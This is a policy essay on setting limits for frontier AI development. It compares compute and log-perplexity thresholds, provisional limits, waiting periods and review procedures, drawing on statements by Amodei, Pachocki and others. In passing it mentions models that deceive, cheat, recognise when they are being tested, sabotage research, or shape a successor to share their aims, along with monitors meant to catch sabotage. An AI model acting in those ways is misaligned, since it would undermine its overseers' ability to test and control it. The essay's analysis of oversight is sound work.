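Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company that acts alone can sometimes lead rivals to follow. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei describing how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This may work for a practice that costs little, but a rival seems less likely to halt a training run worth billions to please job candidates.

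A developer that fixes a threshold alone is at a disadvantage, and would be even after a perfect threat analysis. That is a reason to wait for other developers to do the same, or for a law. Finishing the analysis would help only by making it easier to persuade other developers or lawmakers.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about whether to settle the content of a duty in advance. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) explains that a rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to find the right content beforehand, while a standard costs more to use, because everyone who acts under it has to guess what it will require and courts have to decide each case afresh.

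The number of cases therefore matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding the right threshold for dangerous models costs $50 million and checking each model against it costs $1 million, while judging a model without a threshold costs $10 million. For five models, using a threshold costs $55 million and case-by-case judgement costs $50 million. For six, the totals are $56 million and $60 million. So the threshold is worth setting only if it will apply to at least six models. If AI changes so quickly that the regulator has to repeat the analysis every year, the threshold must apply to at least six models each year to be worth setting.

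Two features of frontier AI favour waiting. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they can afford the lawyers and engineers needed to work under a vague duty. What a rule should require also changes fast, so a rule may be out of date before it has done enough good to justify the work of making it. A regulator who waits can meanwhile learn from the developers, for instance about how much different safeguards cost.

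The harm that errors could cause is a reason not to wait. Judging people afterwards keeps them careful if they expect to pay for the harm they do, but no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and no court could compensate the dead. A regulator could avoid this problem by judging each model after its evaluation but before its release, which would suit a small industry. But its judgment would come too late for dangers that arise before then, such as the theft of the weights or the model's use inside the company.

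Kaplow also distinguishes whether lawmakers settle a rule's content beforehand from how simple they make the rule. Critics of early thresholds tend to confuse the two. A detailed early rule could treat a coding model and a model trained on virus genomes differently. Much of Hooker's objection to compute thresholds is to their simplicity, which waiting doesn't fix, because a government could finish its analysis and still write a single crude number into law.

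Fast change is a particular problem for thresholds written into law, because they can stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26 FLOP. It also forecasts that the number of models crossing these thresholds each year will grow at an increasing rate. A threshold that legislators meant for a few exceptional models would then cover a large part of the industry without anyone having decided that it should. Raising it might still be politically awkward, because a legislator who did so would look responsible for the next accident.

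By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule would be more worthwhile with 165 models than it is with five, though not necessarily this rule. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, suggests dynamic thresholds to policymakers, along with other ways of choosing which models to examine. Hooker's critique therefore seems to be aimed more at static thresholds than at thresholds in general.

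### Two central banks and their unemployment thresholds

Central banks have tested public thresholds under much better conditions than AI developers face. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England wanted to encourage borrowing and spending by convincing people that interest rates would stay low. The Fed said it expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, and the Bank of England promised not to raise its rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Both made exceptions in case inflation rose too high.

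| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold announced** | December 2012, with unemployment at 7.7% | August 2013, with unemployment at 7.8% |
| **When the bank expected to reach it** | around mid-2015 | 2016 |
| **When unemployment got there** | April 2014 | the three months to February 2014 |
| **When the bank dropped the number** | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| **First rise in interest rates** | December 2015, with unemployment at 5.0% | November 2017, with unemployment at 4.3% |

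The Fed was wrong by about a year and the Bank of England by more than two. Unemployment was also a poor guide to how much the economy could grow before prices rose too fast, which was what the banks cared about. In the United States, unemployment fell partly because people had stopped looking for work. In Britain, productivity was so weak that companies had to hire more people to produce the same amount. Both banks replaced the unemployment threshold with a broader judgement just before they would have reached it. The Bank of England then cut its rate in 2016, before it had raised it at all.

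Neither bank broke its promise, since both had said that reaching the threshold would not automatically lead to a rate rise. But people who took the 7% threshold as a sign of when British rates would go up were wrong by more than three years. If institutions with decades of monthly statistics and hundreds of economists can choose a proxy that fails within eight months, AI developers should not expect to do better with a loss score whose consequences they have never observed.

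The comparison is less helpful for judging the harm a badly chosen threshold can do. The banks had promised not to act until they reached a threshold, after which they were free to use their judgement. An AI limit does the reverse, because it forbids developers to go further once they reach it, which is when judgement is hardest. A central bank can also reverse a mistaken rate decision at its next meeting, whereas nobody can recall stolen model weights. The banks did not measure unemployment themselves or profit from a particular figure, so they had little opportunity or incentive to manipulate it.

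After the failure, the Fed apparently lost faith in using an unemployment figure but still believed in conditional promises. In September 2020 it again said that it would keep rates near zero until certain conditions held. It gave a figure for inflation, but for jobs it referred only to its own assessment of maximum employment.

### Waiting while development continues

The main reply to all these arguments is that postponing a threshold until the analysis is ready would be neutral only if developers also paused. They keep training models in the meantime, and until the government acts, the boldest developer decides how high capability or compute goes.

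The analysis may also fall further behind. In the essay OpenAI published, Pachocki writes that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring will progress fast enough to match. He also expects the main methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. Painter saw the start of this in early 2025. METR had spent months designing research tasks that took human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. He concluded that it was becoming difficult to make tests hard enough to show what a model cannot do. Someone who waits for a complete analysis of the next generation of models may still be waiting when the generation after it arrives.

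Waiting also gives developers a reason to finish the threat analysis quickly. Without a limit, a developer loses nothing when the analysis runs late, and may even gain from it. Once a limit is in force, each month of delay costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to pay for the research that would let it continue. Painter has seen a mild form of this effect inside companies, where if-then commitments led managers to hire more security and safety staff than he thinks they otherwise would have. His evidence is informal and he has an interest in the success of these policies, but the incentive he describes is easy to understand.

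Some people would accept the condition and stop development too. Manheim thinks the right first step is to stop all training until there are agreed rules. Anthropic has done something similar on a smaller scale by delaying its next pretraining run. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), although smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time.

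But halting until the analysis is done also sets a limit before the analysis is done, at the level of the most capable existing models. Larsen and colleagues assess almost exactly this version of Pachocki's proposal, in which developers train nothing with a lower perplexity than those models for at least the next few months. They are untroubled that nobody knows what models below that score would be like, because they think alignment, security and society's readiness are all inadequate now. Critics who reject even this temporary halt can still make a good case against a particular number, but they also need to explain what would count as a finished analysis and what developers may train until then.

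## The case for a provisional number or a fixed procedure

People who distrust both a guessed number and an open-ended wait have two other options. A government or a group of developers can bind itself to a cautious number now and state in advance how it will revise that number. Or it can bind itself only to a procedure, which names the body that will set the number, the evidence that body must weigh and perhaps a deadline. The main difference is that a provisional number restrains developers from the first day, while a procedure on its own lets them carry on until the body decides.

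### Releasing a commitment early

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes the best-known argument for starting before the analysis is ready. He wants companies to treat an if-then commitment as they would a new software product, publishing a rough version, trying it, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. He accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, and admits that such commitments will often be vague and poorly justified at first. But he thinks research alone could easily take decades to mature, and that moving too slowly could mean living with a lot of risk.

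He also asks critics to complain less about missing rigour and more about companies that don't keep revising their policies. Outsiders can check whether a company updates its policy often, and whether it lists its unanswered questions and later answers them. A company that lists the same open question three years in a row has probably stopped working on it.

One weakness of the comparison with software is that a company can patch a faulty app the following week and learn from the faults, whereas people might discover that a limit is too high only through a catastrophe. Karnofsky's approach therefore suits the parts of a commitment where mistakes do little harm, such as which tests to run and who sees the results. It works for the level of a limit only if the first version is set cautiously low.

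A provisional number also works only if the time between versions produces evidence. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now expects researchers to learn a great deal from extra time because today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. If he is right, a provisional number would mostly have caused delay in 2023 but is a better idea now.

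### Early warnings

An early-warning trigger is the easiest kind of provisional number to justify, because crossing it leads only to more testing. Full tests for dangerous capabilities can take months, so a developer picks a simple measure it can check quickly and must run the full tests if the score is high enough. METR has offered developers a policy template that works this way.

In its 2024 policy, for example, Magic said that if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of competitive programming problems, it would adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards before substantial further development or public deployment. The best public models then scored slightly below 50%, so a Magic model above that score might have had capabilities that no public model had. Magic had not found that danger begins at 50%.

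Magic's 50% threshold soon became outdated. In January 2025, about half a year after Magic published the policy, DeepSeek reported a score of about 66% for its R1 model on a newer selection of the benchmark's problems. By then, a Magic model scoring 50% would have been well behind the leaders but would still have triggered a full round of testing. That mistake is tolerable, but it would be worse if a model with a mediocre coding score turned out to be good at biology, since a coding benchmark would give little warning of that.

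An early warning also has to leave time for the full tests. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a developer's models gain 4 points a month on a benchmark, that the developer runs the benchmark every three months, and that the full tests take two months. A model could gain 12 points before anyone sees the warning and another 8 before the full results arrive. The developer should therefore set the warning at least 20 points below the lowest score at which it thinks serious danger is plausible. If the models improve twice as fast, the margin has to double too, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

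Sudden jumps are harder to deal with. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began when the company switched to a better pretrained model, and a margin based on steady progress would not have allowed for that. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Pachocki notes in OpenAI's essay that GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he thinks a measure of pretraining will stay informative for longer. A policy built on early warnings therefore needs somebody to replace the tests as well as the numbers.

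Governments could also use provisional triggers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed one in June 2026. Its framework for regulation would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These criteria would determine only which developers have to follow the rules. The company wants them reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with capability thresholds, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

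### The proposals of November 2026

The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic's leaders published in November 2026 go further, because they would stop some development altogether. They mostly fix a procedure and leave the number undecided.

Pachocki gives no number for his limit, but he says it should stay in place until there is a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He hopes this first limit would lead to a common way of setting later ones.

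The milestone is the most useful part of this proposal, because it shows developers what work would let them continue. But a "successor" to today's monitors could be slightly better or vastly better. Before the first developer announces success, somebody has to decide whether a successor must catch nine in ten sabotage attempts or 999 in a thousand. The answer depends on how much damage the missed attempts could do, so the proposal needs a threat analysis for the milestone as well as for the limit.

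On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put forward a broader version in a statement published by OpenAI. They call for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would keep such limits even for a perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour measuring capability by perplexity alongside other evaluations, and want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

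Altman and Brockman say that the limits can evolve as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow, but they do not say whose confidence counts. They also give only reasons to loosen a limit, which makes the procedure more a timetable than a safeguard. A fuller version would say what happens if a monitor that researchers trusted turns out to miss things. As UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out, they also do not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

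Amodei answers both of those questions in the essay he published a few hours earlier. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI reports that he gives the example of CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing. He proposes no values himself. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he sketched the same idea in September, describing checkpoints that a model could pass only with evidence of specific safety properties.

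Leaving the threshold to an agency has advantages, because the agency has no commercial interest in the number and can change it faster than a legislature can. But no threshold applies until the agency sets one, and an agency with a small staff and a difficult question may take years. A law could cover this gap with a cautious default that applies until the agency replaces it, which would also give developers a reason to help the agency finish.

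The agency would also face the uncertainty that made the law's drafters leave the number out. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, doubts that the agency could avoid contested judgement calls, given the current science of risk assessment. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products. But to slow development, he would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, and he thinks capability thresholds combined with safety arguments are the wrong tool at present.

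The think tank IFP suggests another fixed procedure with a milder consequence. The procedure would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them based on careful analysis, and give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere when they exceed one. A company might, for instance, move its computers and staff to new applications of existing AI. An unnecessary restriction would then be less costly, because the company could still earn money from the computers it had bought.

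### Waiting periods

Amodei does name one number, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could be used to help build the next one. In the passage Lifland quotes, the rule would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could extend the initial period substantially.

A waiting period lets drafters skip part of the threat analysis. Amodei describes AI's contribution to AI research as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human involvement or understanding. Nobody knows where on this spectrum the serious danger begins. Drafters do not need to find that point, because a waiting period slows the whole process, and the number of days is easy to revise later.

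Anthropic is trying a shorter version. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, under a rule quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei presents this as an experiment and admits that it is much less than he wants the law to require. The company may lengthen the period over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times).

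Lifland's group used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of both waiting periods. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up AI research. The estimate for the longer period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He concludes that the longer period is helpful but not nearly enough.

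That assumption matters because waiting periods also depend on a capability threshold. Suppose the law counts a model as "significantly" better if it improves on the last one by 10% on some index, and a company trains five successive models that each improve by 4%. None of them has to wait, although the fifth is more than 20% better than the model the company started with. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the latest one that has completed its wait. Somebody would still have to choose the index and the percentage, but a poor choice would only start a waiting period at the wrong time, which does less harm than setting a permanent limit at the wrong level.

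AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler rule: companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some number of months earlier, with nine as the best guess. Nobody would have to judge how much better the model is. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. However, nine months would hold companies back far more than two weeks would, and they would presumably oppose it much more strongly.

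### Three policies when the danger point is unknown

A made-up example shows when a provisional limit is better than either a permanent one or waiting. Suppose danger begins at a log-perplexity (lower means more capable) of 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 or 0.66, all equally likely. If developers reach the danger point, the harm is 100. If they stop earlier than they needed to, the loss is 5 for each extra step of 0.02.

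With a permanent limit of 0.76, nobody reaches the danger point, but developers may give up as many as four safe steps. With a limit of 0.74, they give up fewer safe steps but have a one in five chance of disaster.

| Danger begins at | Cost of a limit at 0.76 | Cost of a limit at 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.72 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.68 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.66 | 20 | 15 |
| **Average** | **10** | **26** |

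The stricter limit is much better on average, although the looser one is better in four cases out of five. The stricter limit's advantage depends on how bad a miss is. If a miss caused a loss of only 20, the average loss would be 10 under both limits, and if it caused a smaller loss, the looser limit would be better on average.

Now suppose a perfect study could reveal the danger point and let developers stop exactly one step short of it. If there is no limit in the meantime, the expected loss from waiting for the study is 100 times the chance that somebody crosses the danger point first. Waiting is therefore better than the permanent limit at 0.76 only if that chance is below 10%. If developers start at 0.76 and reach 0.74 before the study is done, the chance is already 20%. So waiting for even a perfect study is better only if developers are more likely than not to stay above 0.74 until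 it is done.

A provisional limit keeps developers at 0.76 while the study runs, then moves to the level the study supports. Its expected loss has two parts. The first is the loss from delay, which is smaller than the loss from a permanent limit because the delay ends. The second is 100 times the chance that somebody later loosens the limit wrongly, perhaps because a company pressed for a decision before the study was finished. Suppose the delay causes an average loss of 3 and the chance of wrong loosening is 2%. The total is then 5, compared with 10 for the permanent limit and 20 for waiting, if developers would have reached 0.74.

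If the chance of wrongly loosening the provisional limit is above 7%, however, the permanent limit becomes the best of the three. The provisional limit remains better than waiting as long as that chance is below 17%. The case for a provisional limit therefore depends less on where it starts than on how reliably the people who revise it can resist pressure, and it is hard to be confident about probabilities this small.

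The study would still be useful if it could show only that 0.74 was safe, because developers could then move one step and stop again, which is roughly what Pachocki means by successive limits. Moving that step saves 5 if 0.74 is safe and loses 100 if it is not, so it is worth doing only when the chance of danger at 0.74 is below one in 21, or just under 5%. That chance starts at 20%, so without new evidence the limit should stay where it is, however much time has passed.

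The example leaves out a lot. Danger probably grows gradually rather than starting at a single score, and nobody knows whether 0.76 is safe. The ratio of 100 to 5 is also an assumption, and people who disagree about it will disagree about the answer.

### Commitment and flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility*, a 2006 economics paper by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, studies a similar choice in personal saving. It considers a person who expects to learn something about their needs each year, such as that the roof is leaking and they should spend more this year, but who also expects to be tempted to spend too much. With complete freedom, they will sometimes give in to temptation, but if they commit to saving an exact amount, they can't fix the roof.

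Nobody else can tell whether the roof is really leaking or the person is making an excuse. If a rule let the person save less in years of real need, they could claim a need every year and always save less. Amador and his colleagues found that, under fairly general conditions on how likely the different needs are, the best arrangement is for the person to commit their future self to a minimum level of saving, with freedom to save more. They should leave themselves less freedom when the temptation is stronger.

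A limit on AI works in much the same way. A developer may stop well short of the limit if it learns something worrying, but privately concluding that its model is safe does not entitle it to go past the limit, since commercial pressure would tempt it to reach that conclusion anyway. On this reasoning, a developer should not be able to loosen its limit on evidence that only it can see.

But some evidence about AI is easier to check than a stranger's roof. For example, an outside laboratory could test whether a new monitor catches deliberate sabotage. If outsiders can verify the evidence, a rule can depend on it, and a provisional limit can keep much of the protection of a permanent one while allowing for new knowledge. Otherwise, the result favours a fixed limit. Pachocki's milestone should therefore be something that a sceptical outsider can confirm.

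### Whether a revisable limit is a limit at all

One objection to both middle courses is that a limit people can change will not stop anyone who badly wants to pass it. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's delay in pretraining, which will last until the company is satisfied with its own progress. It is equally sceptical of the 14-day wait, because safety work is exempt and the company decides what qualifies. Much research on controlling models also makes them more useful, so the exemption could be large.

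thezvi has similar doubts about Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments and audits. He supports them but asks who would decide whether an assessment is good enough, and he expects that a company that wanted to could game the requirement. If a procedure requires only that a developer submit evidence before a limit rises, it will get evidence of some kind from everyone.

Other critics would not allow the limit to be revised. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The example above gives this view some support, because the permanent limit was the better choice once the chance of wrongly loosening the limit was above 7%. Someone who expects companies to capture the agency that reviews the limit could reasonably think the chance is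 higher.

Even a permanent ban can be revised, because a later Congress can repeal it. People therefore have to choose how hard a limit should be to change and who may change it. Supporters of provisional limits propose several safeguards that make it less likely that a limit will be loosened when it shouldn't be.

The simplest procedure is a notice period. A developer that wanted to raise a limit would have to publish its reasons and evidence, say, 90 days in advance. Critics could look for mistakes, and rivals would not have to fear that the developer had already raised the limit in secret. That reassurance matters a good deal in the two-developer example, where each developer keeps to its limit only if it can see the other doing the same. But notice doesn't stop a developer that is willing to ignore criticism, so it works best with a veto.

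The veto comes from requiring outside approval. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives a veto to both the United States and China. Amodei would give one to an agency, which would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process" when it blocks a model, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions against companies. The same process should apply when the agency lets a model through, since a secretive decision to loosen a limit is at least as dangerous. Approval adds little if the approver sees only what the company chooses to show it, or if a government can replace officials who say no.

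Finally, a procedure can make a limit easier to tighten than to loosen. One official might be able to tighten it at once, while loosening it would need outside approval and strong evidence. This makes sense in the example, where a limit at 0.74 is worth moving back to 0.76 if the chance of danger there rises above one in 21. A worrying test result could easily raise the chance that far, but lowering it from 20% to below one in 21 takes a lot of evidence. Amodei's waiting period already has some of this asymmetry, since he would let the agency lengthen it and mentions no power to shorten it.

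This asymmetry has a drawback that its supporters rarely discuss. If any worrying result can tighten the limit at once, and relaxing it again takes a year, a developer has a good reason not to look for worrying results. Developers would lose less by being honest if a tightening lapsed after a few months unless the outside body confirmed it, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. The body could also require certain tests on a fixed schedule, so that developers could not avoid bad news by not testing.

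## Whether compute or training loss can carry a limit

Compute and training loss are popular units for a limit because a developer can know both before it has a finished model to test. It can even forecast the loss before training starts. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss on the company's own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can therefore plan a run that complies with either kind of limit, which it cannot do with a limit on skill at designing viruses. But neither compute nor loss measures danger, so a limit stated in either works only while its relationship to danger stays roughly the same.

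### Counting operations

Developers usually estimate the compute used in pretraining with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total number of operations in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter takes part in for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, which is close to what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model, the formula gives

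C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token, which is not true of many recent models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, only 35 billion of which are active for any one token. Suppose its developer trained it on the same 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP if N counts all the parameters and about 3.2 × 10^24 if it counts only the active ones. The second figure is the better estimate because inactive parameters require no arithmetic. If a rule didn't define N, two people applying it in good faith could get estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 29.

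A definition can easily fix that ambiguity, but computation after pretraining is harder to account for. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because the model writes out many attempts at each problem, and none of this is included in D. A rule can cover it by counting every operation in every phase of training, but the total is then a weaker guide to what a model can do. Rewarding correct proofs builds different abilities from predicting web pages, so two models with the same total could have very different capabilities.

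Distillation causes a different problem. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens written by a larger model takes about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/150 of the compute used for the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. A rule could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's. But the larger model may belong to a rival that never agreed to the copying, and the smaller model's developer may not know how much compute the rival used.

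As Hooker objected, a count of training operations excludes the computation used to run the model afterward. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one solution, and 500 give a chance of more than 99%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, part of a series by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes results of this kind on programming and mathematics tests. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, the cost grew roughly exponentially with the score.

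Repeated attempts are practical only where someone can check an answer easily. An attacker can tell at once whether a break-in worked, but checking a design for a pathogen takes a laboratory and a lot of time. A compute limit is therefore likely to be less effective against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, and less effective against a rich user than against a poor one.

### How a compute limit drifts

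Even if a rule counted all compute perfectly, better algorithms would let developers train a more capable model each year with the same number of operations. The table shows how many FLOP it would take in later years to match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| | If algorithms improve threefold a year | If they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| **After one year** | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
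| **After two years** | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| **After three years** | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The strictest cap in the treaty proposals, MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, lies between the two figures in the last row. It would keep today's 10^26 FLOP model out of reach for just over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster rate.

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough to choose between those columns. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to yearly improvements of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of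 about six at the slow end of that range and nearly 150 at the fast end. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year.

These estimates may be too low for the next few years. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Tenobrus, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests that a very large part of the speed-up AI brings to AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, the rate will rise as models do more of the research.

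Small training runs also appear to gain less from algorithmic progress than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations from the same period and found that some of the biggest gains depend on scale. An algorithm that saves a lot of compute in a huge run may save little in a small one, and the paper concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed. This mildly favors a low cap, because developers under it would be training small models. It also means that a regulator can't rely on a single rate of progress to decide how fast to lower the cap.

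A treaty could still lower its compute cap on a schedule, for example by dividing it by three each year. If training efficiency actually improved sixfold each year, the capability allowed under the cap would keep growing as though compute were doubling annually. If efficiency improved by less than a factor of two each year, the cap would tighten much faster than intended and would soon forbid models that people already use safely.

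### What log-perplexity measures

A limit on training loss avoids part of this problem, because a better training algorithm shows up as a lower loss. The formula for log-perplexity is:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

The text has n tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token before seeing it, p₂ is the probability it gave the second after seeing the first, and so on. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, L is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, about 2.8 in this example, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

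A log-perplexity of L can also be converted back into a probability, e^−L, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. The table shows this conversion for the scores OpenAI published, assuming the company used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| **0.99 (GPT-3.5)** | 37% | Fluent conversation |
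| **0.91 (GPT-4)** | 40% | Productive reasoning in written steps |
| **Below 0.8** | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| **About 0.76** | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| **0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached)** | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, so far unknown |

This measure rises only from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and models that can do new mathematics. A limit on this measure would have to be precise to the second decimal place, so small measurement errors would matter a great deal.

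The text being predicted is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki says in a footnote that he chose it because OpenAI relies most on the numbers from that code. He also warns that code is a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. The same warning could apply to a future model that another company trains mainly on biology or video.

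### Reading one company's series

The series is good evidence about OpenAI's progress in pretraining because the test text stays the same. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings improvements. Many people had doubted this during the years when OpenAI's scores barely moved.

It is much weaker evidence about which abilities come at which score, because people matched abilities to scores afterwards and could have picked other abilities. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted the matches, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes the same point in a comment quoted by thezvi.

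This doubt predates these models. A contributor to the forum thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* argued that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. People were impressed by what the model could do, which the score did not predict.

The scores also describe particular models, so they do not show exactly where abilities emerge. If mathematicians first saw groundbreaking results from a model at 0.76, the ability might have become possible anywhere between 0.76 and the score of the last model they had tried. Better post-training might have drawn it out of that earlier model too. So even with hindsight, the series does not show that a limit at 0.77 would have prevented those results.

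Ord's more basic worry is that the shape of the graph comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and gives two reasons for caution. One is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has roughly twice as many tokens to choose from, so each one tends to cover more text and be harder to predict. If its tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a model that scored 0.91 would be better than GPT-4 but appear equal to it. This could make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it could not explain the steep improvement since GPT-5.3 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

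The other reason is that the test set is small, as OpenAI admits. A different sample of code would have given somewhat different scores. This matters more for a limit that other companies would have to apply to other texts than for a comparison of two OpenAI models, because those are scored on the same sample and a file that is unusually hard for one is usually hard for the other. If switching samples moved a score by 0.02, the change would be as large as the whole range in which Pachocki expects the next surprises.

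### Low scores and real ability

Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports a sharper objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, had developed a similar objection in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), months before OpenAI's proposal.

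Veličković and colleagues studied models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. They proved that if a common type of model confidently copies some long strings correctly, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly while still getting an excellent log-perplexity score. This can happen because the score is an average over all the digits. Suppose a model is almost certain of the first 999 digits and right about them, but gives the correct last digit a probability of only 1%. It will get the string wrong, yet its log-perplexity is about 0.005. The researchers also compared a string of zeros with a string that ended in a 1, using both a small model of their own and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, their scores drew closer, while the chance of copying the second string correctly collapsed.

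Average loss could mask dangerous abilities in the same way. Suppose that writing a working cyberattack depends on only one token in 10,000, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 0.00025, which nobody would notice.

The same researchers show that a less accurate model can have a better (lower) perplexity score. For example, a model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always assigns 99% probability to its answer has a log-perplexity of 0.47. A model that answers 85% correctly and always assigns 85% probability to its answer has a log-perplexity of 0.42. The first model scores worse because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply.

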